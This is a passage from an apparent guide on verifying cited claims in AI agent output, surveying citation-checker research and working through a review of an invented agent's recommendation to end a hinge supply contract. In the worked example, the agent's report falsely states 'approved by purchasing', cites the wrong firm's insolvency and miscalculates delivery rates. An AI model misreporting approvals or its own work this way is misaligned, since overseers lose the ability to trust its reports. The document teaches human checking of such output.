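A checker's reason for flagging a claim deserves less trust than the flag. In *GANDR*, the checker and the annotators chose the same label, out of four, for only 45.8% of claims. They often agreed that a claim lacked support but disagreed about what was wrong with it, and the researchers didn't test the checker's written reasons. Hirsch and colleagues found that the sentences their checker picked as evidence matched the annotators' choice for 75% of statements. People also catch fewer errors when they read a model's justification instead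 of the source, so the checker should display the source passage.

### What exact rules can settle

Parts of every step need no judgement. A fixed rule is cheaper there, and it gives the same answer every time.

| Step | Exact rule | Model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Split into claims | Does every amount and date in the output appear in a claim? | Where does one claim end and the next begin? |
| Match citations | Which source number follows the claim? | Does the citation also cover the sentence before? |
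| Fetch the source | Does the link open? Is invoice 2207 in the purchasing system? | Is this the document the agent meant? |
| Find the passage | Does the quotation appear word for word? | Which clause bears on a paraphrased claim? |
| Judge support | Does 38 × £460 equal £17,480? | Does clause 7.2 cover a short delivery? |
| Report a reason | Copy the passage and its location | What does the passage leave unsupported? |

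Software that checks citations against databases is limited by what those databases cover. Naboulsi used software to check whether cited works existed, and its results matched human judgments on just 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it couldn't tell invented works from real ones missing from its databases. Naboulsi had to use a model with web search to recheck 31,980 citations.

It makes sense to check citations with rules first and give a model only the cases they can't settle. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) did this for the individual fields of academic references, and exact matching settled 94.1% of the fields. On a sample of the rest, the model agreed with a person 80.4% of the time.

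Software can also compare the numbers in a claim with those in its source, but this rule is unreliable in free text. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a checker that their company sells, which includes such a rule. On a public test set, the rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. It can wrongly reject a total of £17,480, for example, when the sources give only a delivery of 38 pallets and a price of £460 each. The rule is much safer when each number has its own field, as an invoice total does.

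### Small checkers and large judges

The judging model can be a small one trained only for this task or a large general one following instructions. Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *AttributionBench*, which combined seven collections of claims labelled by people. Even a version of GPT-3.5 trained on the task scored only around 80% on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. A model with 770 million parameters, small by current standards, was trained on 13,000 examples and did about as well as GPT-4 with instructions alone.

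*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a small trained checker that matched GPT-4 at a four-hundredth of the cost. GPT-4 generated its training examples, which included realistic mistakes. Seo, Han and colleagues later tested a version with seven billion parameters, which scored 81.2%, compared with 85.4% for OpenAI's o1 and 86.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The small checker fell behind mainly on claims that required several steps of reasoning. Adding nine worked examples to the instructions, which is easy to do, improved all but one of the 12 large models in the study.

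Those large models are now old. The best current comparison is LLM-AggreFact, a public test set that came out of the MiniCheck work. According to *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, it combines 11 collections of claims, with a source text and an expert's label for each claim. Checkers are scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they keep and the share of unsupported claims they catch. Random guessing would score 50%.

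On 15 November 2026, the best published average was 79.5%, from nimble-v4-max, a 27-billion-parameter model built for closed questions. A nine-billion-parameter version scored 77.8%. Hobbs and Hinson also report 79.5% for their product, which puts every claim to two fast specialised models. It adds a large general-purpose model unless both of the others confidently accept the claim. They don't name the three models, but they ran each alone on a sample of 2,992 claims:

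| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Fast model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Large general model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The gap between the combined system and the large model alone could easily be chance, so a buyer may get much the same accuracy from one large model and a page of instructions. The middle columns show a more useful difference: the fast models accept about a third of the unsupported claims, while the large model accepts a fifth but also rejects a fifth of the supported ones. The large model is the better choice for a decisive claim, because a missed error may lose the payment, while a false alarm takes only a minute to check.

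Accuracy also varies widely with the material, which an average doesn't show. The combined system scored 91% on one collection and 60% on ExpertQA, which covers questions written by specialists. *AttributionBench* reported a top score of 62% on ExpertQA, on a slightly different measure, so scores have changed very little in more than two years despite better models. The labels may be part of the reason. When Seo, Han and colleagues rechecked 100 ExpertQA claims, the number labelled unsupported fell from 50 to 29, and another 14 proved too ambiguous to label. Across all 14 test sets, 6.7% of the labels were wrong and 9.1% of the claims were ambiguous.

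### How far checkers agree with people

On other material, software agrees with human reviewers closely in some studies and poorly in others. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on citations in Chinese legal reports with an expert's and found a kappa of 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) had two people and an automatic scorer judge the same 100 claims. The people rated 78 and 82 of them as supported, but the scorer rated only 32 as supported in its first run because it separated full from partial support much more strictly than the people did.

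The eight judges in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* also erred mainly by being too strict. Their kappas for support ran from 0.58 to 0.70. They rejected at least 86% of each type of claim that the researchers had falsified, but also 18 to 47% of the claims that the source supported. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, and price didn't predict accuracy.

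That catch rate probably overstates how well the judges perform. The researchers planted the errors, for example by changing a date or reversing a statement's meaning, and an agent's own mistakes can be harder to spot. The test also used only one long report. On the public test set, which contains errors that models made unprompted, the best systems miss a fifth or more.

### What causes the mistakes

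A checker often fails because it doesn't have the evidence. In *AttributionBench*, this accounted for 26.8% of more than 300 errors. The annotators had read the whole web page, while the model had only an extract. *Peerify* (2026) examined 150 cases in which checkers had failed to recognise a supported claim. In 36% of them, the search step hadn't found the right passage. In another 55%, the checker had the passage but marked the claim down because one detail, such as a count, didn't exactly match the source. For a long contract, the company should give the checker whole sections and use search only to locate them.

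Citations to tables are hard to check because software often flattens tables into plain text. A row from a purchase order might become "40 460 18,400", with nothing to show which number is the price. Scans and badly divided pages cause similar problems. *TASCopilot* (2026), which describes a research assistant that extracts facts from physics papers, reports that people reviewed 268 facts the software had marked as supported and found 27 with the right value but a defective quotation. Where the same data exists in the ledger, an exact lookup by row and column is better than using a model.

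A checker that reads one source at a time will also reject claims that need several sources together, such as the price match. Li and colleagues joined all the evidence for a claim before judging it, which solves that problem but doesn't detect an irrelevant third document. A checker can address both problems by judging the joined text, then removing one source at a time to see whether the verdict changes. Published accuracy figures may reveal little about how well checkers handle such claims. *Verify with Caution* (2025), for example, limits its analysis of checkers to claims tested against a single document.

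An ambiguous claim has no single correct verdict. If 40 pallets have left Halden's yard but not reached the warehouse, whether "Halden delivered 40 pallets" is true depends on what "delivered" means. Seo, Han and colleagues traced most of the ambiguity they found to incomplete sources and to wording with more than one meaning. Much of the rest came from rounding and from differences in background knowledge, such as whether a reader knows that the "Red Devils" in a source are the Manchester United named in the claim. A checker needs an "unclear" label for ambiguous claims so that it doesn't have to mark them true or false.

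The judge may also share the writer's mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them, and they were more likely to accept their own. When the same assistant for physics papers had its model recheck its own work, the model missed more than half the errors. It flagged 32 of 69 wrong values, along with 30 of 224 correct facts. *TASCopilot* fairly calls the result "a triage aid and not a verdict".

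Using a different model as the judge has limited benefit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that on one set of mostly multiple-choice tests, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, they would match 33% of the time by chance. The furniture maker should still choose a judge from another developer, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent checks.

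### One hundred claims

Suppose an agent produces 100 cited claims, 40 of which are unsupported, and a checker flags 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On average, it flags 38 claims, 32 of them correctly. If a better agent produces 100 claims with only five unsupported, the same checker flags an average of 13.5 claims, four of them correctly.

| | 40 unsupported | 5 unsupported |
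|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged | 32 | 4 |
| Supported claims flagged | 6 | 9.5 |
| Total flagged | 38 | 13.5 |
| Flags that are right | 84% | 30% |
| Total passed | 62 | 86.5 |
| Unsupported claims among those passed | 8 (13%) | 1 (1.2%) |

With the poor agent, a flag is almost always correct, but about one in eight claims that pass is unsupported. With the good agent, passes are fairly reliable, but about seven in ten flags are false alarms. A reviewer who sees that many false alarms may soon stop reading the flags and miss the rare real error.

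In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), three checkers largely agreed about which of 300 cited sentences had support. But when one checker flagged a sentence, another marked it as supported 60 to 80% of the time. The rarity of errors may also help explain this odd result.

The example is optimistic because it assumes a checker with a balanced accuracy of 85%. Hobbs and Hinson report that, on the full test set, their product caught 77.2% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 18.1% of supported ones. At those rates, the good agent's 100 claims would produce about 21 flags, and only four would be correct.

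The share of flagged claims is also a poor estimate of the share that are bad. The good agent's flag rate is 13.5%, nearly three times its real error rate. A company that has measured its checker can correct for this:

Share unsupported = (flag rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For the good agent, that is (13.5 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10) = 5%. The correction gives an overall figure but doesn't show which claims are bad. Chaganti ran two small checkers on the same 9,226 claims. They rated 51% and 52% of the claims as supported, but disagreed on a quarter of the individual claims. Raising one checker's pass mark from 0.3 to 0.7 cut the support rate in one run from 67% to 49%, so a support rate means little without its pass mark.

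To measure the two rates, the company needs claims from its own documents that its staff have already judged. The sample has to be fairly large, because if a checker catches 32 of 40 known errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. *Verify with Caution* also found that checkers misjudge different systems by different amounts, so the company should measure again when it changes the agent.

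Of the furniture maker's 1,000 claims a day, 50 are unsupported. The checker in the example would flag 135 claims a day and miss 10 of the unsupported ones. At 33 seconds per claim, the time people took with passages in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the finance manager would need about 74 minutes to check the flagged claims, compared with more than nine hours for all 1,000.

### What a checker removes and what it can't see

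The software should block any output that fails an exact check on invoice numbers, links, quotations or sums before the finance manager sees it, because a person adds nothing to these checks.

A checker can also return unsupported claims to the agent. In Hirsch and colleagues' system, the judge describes exactly which facts the passages don't cover, and the model that chose the passages tries again. Too many retries weaken the check. If a bad claim has a 20% chance of passing each time the agent rewords it, it has a 49% chance of passing within three attempts. The company should allow one retry and log it.

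When both fast models in the *GauntletScore* test were confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time. Only a fifth of the claims met that condition, but the company could accept those without human review when little depends on them.

A citation checker uses only the claim and the text it receives. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) divides the checking of an AI answer into three layers: whether the answer matches the retrieved material, whether the system retrieved the right material, and whether that material is correct. A citation checker works on the first layer. It can't detect that a relevant email is missing, so it doesn't flag Halden's dispute about the pallets. It also can't detect that an amendment in another file has replaced clause 14.1 of the Corran contract.

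When six people with food science experience used *VArify*, some noticed gaps in the retrieved material because they already knew the subject. If a fact was missing from both the material and the user's own knowledge, nothing on the screen could reveal it. The fraudster's version of invoice 2207 is such a case. A checker would report full support for every claim that matched that version, including the bank account.

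## Reviewing a cited recommendation before acting

A person has to look for what a citation checker can't detect. She can do so in this order:

1. Name the action and what it would cost to undo.
2. List the decisive claims.
3. Open their sources and read around the cited passages.
4. Confirm that each source is the current version and covers the right dates.
5. Redo the calculations.
6. Search once for contrary evidence, without the agent.
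7. Confirm who has the authority to act.
8. Approve, narrow, return or refuse the recommendation.
9. Record the checks.

### A proposal to end a contract

Orrell Fittings, an invented supplier, sells the furniture maker 80,000 hinges a year. On 1 October, the agent recommends: "End the Orrell contract today and buy from Marlow Hardware instead." It has drafted the letter, and the finance manager must decide whether it goes out. The agent's report contains 20 claims and cites six sources. These are its main claims:

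| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| The company may end the contract at once if fewer than 90% of a quarter's deliveries arrive on time | Supply contract, clause 11.2 |
| Orrell delivered 70% of orders on time from July to September | Delivery log |
| Orrell has gone into administration, a form of insolvency | News report |
| Inspectors rejected two batches of Orrell's hinges in August | Inspection log |
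| Marlow can supply the same hinge from 1 November at £2.10 | Marlow's quotation |
| Changing supplier will save £20,000 a year | Marlow's quotation; Orrell's latest invoice, at £2.35 a hinge |

### The action and the decisive claims

The action here is sending the letter. If the company sent it and then changed its mind, Orrell could refuse to take the company back or charge it more. If Marlow then delivered late, production would stop once the six-week stock of hinges ran out. An email asking Orrell about late deliveries would leave nothing to undo, so it would need very little checking.

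To find the decisive claims, the finance manager goes through them one by one and asks whether she would still send the letter if that claim were false. She would still send it if the claim about the two rejected batches were false, so only the other five claims in the table are decisive. She also asks what else must be true for the letter to be a good idea. She notices that the agent never claimed that the company can leave without paying anything, and adds this to her list.

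Reviewers who are short of time check only some claims, so it helps to choose those claims deliberately. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 peer reviewers and surveyed 203 researchers with peer review experience. The interviewees mostly checked citations behind claims they thought important, such as a comparison with the best existing method. They tended to skip citations in background sections, especially if the argument sounded reasonable. Every claim in the Orrell report sounds reasonable, so plausibility is a poor test there, and it is better to ask what would happen if a claim were false.

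In the survey, 87.7% of respondents named lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations, and 63.1% had trouble finding the exact passage. If a claim the recommendation depends on has no locator, such as a page number, the finance manager should send it back before spending time checking it.

### Reading around the passage

The finance manager starts with the news report because it makes the decision look urgent. The agent accurately quoted the headline, "Orrell enters administration", but the third paragraph names the firm as Orrell Fixings Ltd, which makes wall brackets in another city. The invoices the company receives come from Orrell Fittings Ltd and show a different company number. The public register lists Orrell Fittings as active.

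This gives her time to read the contract properly. If her own supplier had been insolvent, the company might have needed another source of hinges within days, whatever the contract allowed.

Models can usually tell similar names apart when someone asks them to. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) had four models compare the parties in synthetic financial documents with a list of 36 names. The list included near-misses, such as the same company name with "BV" instead of "NV", and the models got about 98% of the answers right. The furniture maker's agent had searched the news for "Orrell" and found a match, but nobody had asked it to compare company names.

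*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for deep research reports, gives useful instructions to the model that checks citations. The model must preserve every condition, scale, date and denominator in the source. It must not fill in a missing premise or treat a page it couldn't open as evidence against the claim. A human reviewer can follow the same rules. For example, if the news site is down, the finance manager should mark the insolvency claim "not checked" and look for another source.

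Marlow's quotation, which comes next, supports both the price and the date. One good citation is a weak reason to trust the next. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use AI tools for their own work. One researcher, who had received inaccurate quotations before, checked a quotation against the source paper, found it correct, and then accepted the next two without checking.

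In the same study, several researchers searched a source for the AI's wording and found nothing, partly because the AI had paraphrased it. One searched a paper for "mind perception theory" without success, then dropped "theory" and found the passage. The finance manager should therefore search for a short phrase, a name or a number before deciding that a passage isn't there.

### Versions, dates and sums

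Clause 11.2 appears in the 2023 contract exactly as the agent cited it. The finance manager asks the purchasing manager whether anyone has changed it since. He sends her an amendment from January 2025 that replaces the clause. The company must now send Orrell a written warning after a bad quarter, and it may end the contract only if the next quarter is bad too. If it leaves early for any other reason, it must pay Orrell £40,000.

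The company therefore can't end the contract today without paying, and the strongest letter it could send for free is a warning. The agent never claimed that leaving was free, and the amendment shows that it isn't. Leaving now would cost £40,000, and Marlow's lower price would save £20,000 over the contract's remaining 12 months, for a net loss of £20,000.

A warning still depends on the delivery rate. The log lists 60 orders that the company placed between July and September. Orrell delivered 42 on time and three late, and the other 15 aren't due until October. The agent divided 42 by 60 to get 70%, but only 45 deliveries were due, so the on-time rate is 42 ÷ 45 = 93%.

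The on-time delivery rate is 42 ÷ 45 = 93%, which is above 90%, so the company has no grounds for a warning either. Two more late deliveries would have lowered it to 40 ÷ 45 = 89%, so the finance manager also asks the warehouse whether it logs the day goods arrive or the day someone books them in. The warehouse logs the arrival day, so the 93% stands.

Both of the agent's numbers were in the log, so she could have confirmed them and still missed the error. In Ahuja's tests, the models scored 100% when they copied specified fields from fund documents, but averaged 80% when they checked whether a closing balance matched the opening balance and a list of transactions. One model scored 32%, which pulled that average down, and the two best scored 97% and 99%. The documents were also cleaner than most real ones. A reviewer with limited time should still spend more of it on the agent's calculations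 than on the figures it copied.

A chart of the orders by due date would have made this mistake easy to see. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people AI answers, a table and a chart builder to check the figures in an article against the underlying data. The participants mainly used charts to test the AI's conclusions.

The last sum is the saving: 80,000 × (£2.35 − £2.10) = £20,000 a year, as the agent reported.

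### Contrary evidence and authority

The finance manager now spends ten minutes searching the shared mailbox and the contracts folder for "Orrell". She does this herself because the agent collected its documents while making a case for leaving and may return the same ones if she asks again. One researcher in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues asked an AI tool for sources three times and received invented references and the same two links.

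She finds an email in which Orrell agreed to replace both rejected batches, and the warehouse's reply that the replacements had passed inspection. This weakens the complaint about quality but doesn't change the decision.

A reviewer could search for contrary evidence indefinitely, so one search with a time limit is enough for most decisions. She should continue only if it turns up something serious, such as a legal dispute. Finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing exists, since she may have used the wrong search term or looked in the wrong folder.

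She checks authority only at this point because the approval required depends on which action is still possible. The agent's report includes the words "approved by purchasing", but the approval system has no such entry. Under the company's rules, the purchasing manager can end a contract only if leaving costs less than £10,000. Leaving this one would have cost £40,000, so the letter would have needed the managing director's approval.

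### The decision and the record

The finance manager should approve a recommendation if every decisive claim holds and the right person has authorised the action. She can narrow the recommendation if the evidence supports only a smaller action. She should return it if the agent could fill a specific gap, and refuse it if a decisive claim is false and no smaller action makes sense.

When a reviewer sends a recommendation back to the agent, she should ask a question, such as "How many deliveries were due?" If she just tells the agent to fix the figures, it may produce a more convincing case for the same recommendation.

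Three of the five decisive claims about Orrell have failed: the right to leave at once, the delivery rate and the insolvency. The other two, Marlow's offer and the saving, are good reasons to ask Orrell for a lower price. The finance manager therefore narrows the recommendation to an email asking Orrell to match £2.10. The purchasing manager can send it on his own authority, and the company loses nothing if Orrell refuses.

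The reviewer records the action and the decisive claims. For each claim, she notes which document and version she opened and the result of the check. She also records the sums she redid, where she searched, who had authority and how long the review took. She marks the claims she skipped "not checked" so that nobody later assumes she confirmed all 20.

If the reviewer confirms a claim using a document the agent didn't cite, the record should show both that the claim is true and that the agent's citation failed to support it. *CompareDR* keeps these two judgements separate and doesn't let extra sources make up for a bad citation. The company needs the first judgement to make its decision and the second to learn how far it can rely on the agent's citations.

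### When a check pays

The Orrell review took about an hour, which the finance manager can't spend on every box of screws. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

Here, *p* is the chance that the claim is false, *d* is the chance that the check finds the error, *L* is the loss the company avoids if the error is found, and *c* is the cost of checking. The table applies the rule to two claims, assuming the finance manager's time costs £45 an hour. The values of *p* and *d* are guesses.

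| | The company may end the Orrell contract at once | A box of screws costs £12 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the claim is false (*p*) | 5% | 5% |
| Chance the check finds it (*d*) | 80% | 80% |
| Loss avoided (*L*) | £20,000 | £6 |
| Value of the check (*p* × *d* × *L*) | £800 | £0.24 |
| Cost of the check (*c*) | £15 (20 minutes) | £0.75 (1 minute) |
| Worth checking? | Yes | No |

With these values, a one-minute check is worth doing if the possible loss is more than about £19. When the possible loss is large, the guesses can be rough. If only one claim in 1,000 were false, checking the right to end the contract would still be worth £16, slightly more than it costs. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating *c* quickly by counting the reasoning steps and sources behind a claim.

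The same rule shows when to stop checking. Suppose that reading the clause and looking through the contracts folder would catch 80% of errors about the right to leave, and asking the purchasing manager would raise that to 95%. The extra 15 percentage points are worth 0.05 × 0.15 × £20,000 = £150, and ten minutes of her time cost £7.50. Having a lawyer raise the figure to 98% would add only £30 and cost £400. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of when workers should check AI output, describes a similar pattern, in which early checks catch obvious errors, while deeper ones need recalculation, outside sources or an expert and take increasing effort.

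*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a formal version of this rule for software that checks an agent's inputs. Moving from one level of checking to the next pays when

extra cost ≤ λ × (1 − g) × μ × (extra share of bad inputs caught)

Here, λ is the loss from an error, μ is the chance that an input is bad, and *g* is the chance that the agent makes a mistake. The factor 1 − *g* matters because checking inputs can't prevent the agent's own mistakes. The delivery log was a good input, but the agent divided by the wrong number. If an agent often makes such mistakes, even a perfect check of its sources has limited value, and the reviewer should spend her time redoing its calculations.

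### How reliable an agent has to be

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how low an agent's error rate must be before checking takes more time than it saves. In one example, a reviewer takes an average of five minutes to find an existing error and ten minutes to repair it. A missed error takes 600 minutes to fix later, so finding one saves 590 minutes.

If there is an error, the reviewer has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding it in the first minute. Finding it saves 590 minutes, so the first minute of checking saves an average of error rate × 590 ÷ 5 minutes. That is more than the minute spent only if the error rate is above 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%.

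In this model, if the agent's error rate is above 0.85%, a reviewer who knows the rate and checks for the ideal length of time leaves an error in 0.85% of tasks. She checks a better agent's work for less time, so the company gets faster work but no fewer errors. The company can reduce errors by making them quicker to find, for example by requiring locators.

Trusting an agent too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. In the same example, a reviewer who thinks the agent makes a tenth as many errors as it does can lose 33.5 minutes per task, including the time lost later to errors she misses. A reviewer who thinks it makes ten times as many errors as it does loses about seven minutes, mostly on unnecessary checking.

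Lijo tested an AI model that reviewed short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. Thirty per cent of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the model was told this rate, no brief had a wrong figure after the review. When it was told the rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure. Telling the model to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped.

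People may behave differently, and the reviewer's instructions included the cost of each check and each missed error. But the result is a good reason for the finance manager to estimate *p* from her own past checks instead of from the supplier's brochure.

### Random checks on one report

Suppose one of the 20 claims in a report is false, and the finance manager checks five at random. Her chance of picking the false claim is 5 ÷ 20 = 25%, and she still has to recognise the error. If two claims are false, her chance of picking at least one is 45%. If only one is false, she would have to check 19 of the 20 to have a 95% chance of picking it. Checking the five decisive claims instead takes about as long and covers every claim that could change the decision.

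A reviewer weighing a recommendation that rests on five cited claims should check all five, even if the agent is usually right. For the best model that Onweller and colleagues tested, the cited page supported the facts about 77% of the time. At that rate, five independent claims would all be supported only about 27% of the time (0.77⁵). For all five to be supported 95% of the time, each would need about a 99% chance of being supported.

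Claims in the same report aren't independent, because one outdated contract can cause errors in several of them. If errors cluster, the chance that all five claims are supported is higher than 27%, but a report with one bad claim is more likely to contain others. Some unsupported claims will also be true. The calculation still shows why a good average isn't enough for a decision that depends on several claims, but it doesn't show how often the decision would be wrong.

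### Random samples for monitoring

Random samples are useful for estimating how often an agent makes mistakes across many similar outputs, such as routine invoices. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance that *k* random checks all come back clean is (1 − *e*)^*k*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

Highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

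After 30 clean checks, the agent could still be wrong up to about 9.5% of the time. After 100, the limit is about 3%, and after 300 it is about 1%. To show the error rate is below the 0.85% threshold in Lijo's example, a company would need 352 clean checks in a row.

The formula assumes that the reviewer finds every error in the outputs she checks. If she finds only 80% of them, the error rate could still be as high as about 12% after 30 clean checks. The checks also have to be independent, so 30 claims from one report don't count as 30 checks. Lijo had 140 clean briefs, which would put the limit at 2.1%, but they came from only 20 sets of filings, and Lijo calls that count generous.

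A sample without errors is evidence only about the kind of work it contains. The company learns almost nothing about how the agent handles contracts from thirty correct invoices. It should also start a new sample when it changes the model. The furniture maker could reasonably accept a possible error rate of 10% for boxes of screws, where a mistake costs £6. For contracts, the finance manager should still check every claim that the recommendation depends on and use the random sample to decide whether the agent should keep doing the work.

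### Does checking use up the time saved?

An agent may seem to save no time if a person has to check everything. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, provides some measured times for this. It considers a workflow in which an expert reviews the model's work and does the task unaided if the result isn't good enough.

According to Lijo's analysis of the test, an expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to write a draft. If every draft were acceptable or needed only trivial repairs, the work would go 404 ÷ (4.5 + 109) = 3.6 times as fast. If the expert had to redo 61% of the drafts from scratch, it would go only 1.12 times as fast. Experts rated that 61% no better than a human expert's work, so the figure probably overstates how many drafts would need redoing.

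Full review therefore limits the saving but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. GPT-5 is an old model now, and drafts from a newer one would probably need less rework. But as long as a review takes 109 minutes, even instant, perfect drafts couldn't make this workflow more than 3.7 times as fast.

Single claims take much less time to check. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people with the whole document took an average of 46 seconds to judge an answer correctly. At that speed, checking all 20 claims about Orrell would take about 15 minutes, and checking the five decisive ones about four. The finance manager's review took longer because she also looked for an amendment, searched the mailbox and confirmed authority. Even so, if the purchasing manager would need a day to prepare the case by hand, an hour's review saves most of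 that day.

A company can also try to review less of the output. Ahuja tested how much a person would have to review to keep errors below 1% of the individual answers. The reviewer would have to check all of the output when the models gave neither sources nor a confidence figure, since there was no basis for choosing what to skip, but only 49% of it when the models gave both.

That saving depended on reviewing the least confident answers first, so it probably came from the confidence figures and not the citations. The limit failed in three of 20 cases. When the models summarised real company filings, their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance. The furniture maker should test the figures on its own documents before using them to skip any review.

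Skipping checks saves time only if errors are quick to fix. Lijo works this out for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Consultants who used GPT-4 after an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes on average, and 60% of them got the right answer. Those who worked without it took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% got the right answer. Using GPT-4 therefore saved 11.5 minutes per task but led to 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 tasks. It saved time overall only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes (11.5 ÷ 0.245).

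The objection is right for some work. Ahuja argues that an AI tool can be worth using even under full review when checking takes much less time than doing the work, as with copying fields from a document. The tool isn't worth using when checking takes nearly as long as making the decision. If contract recommendations take that long to check, the furniture maker could have the agent collect the contract, its amendments and the delivery log, and leave the recommendation to the purchasing manager.
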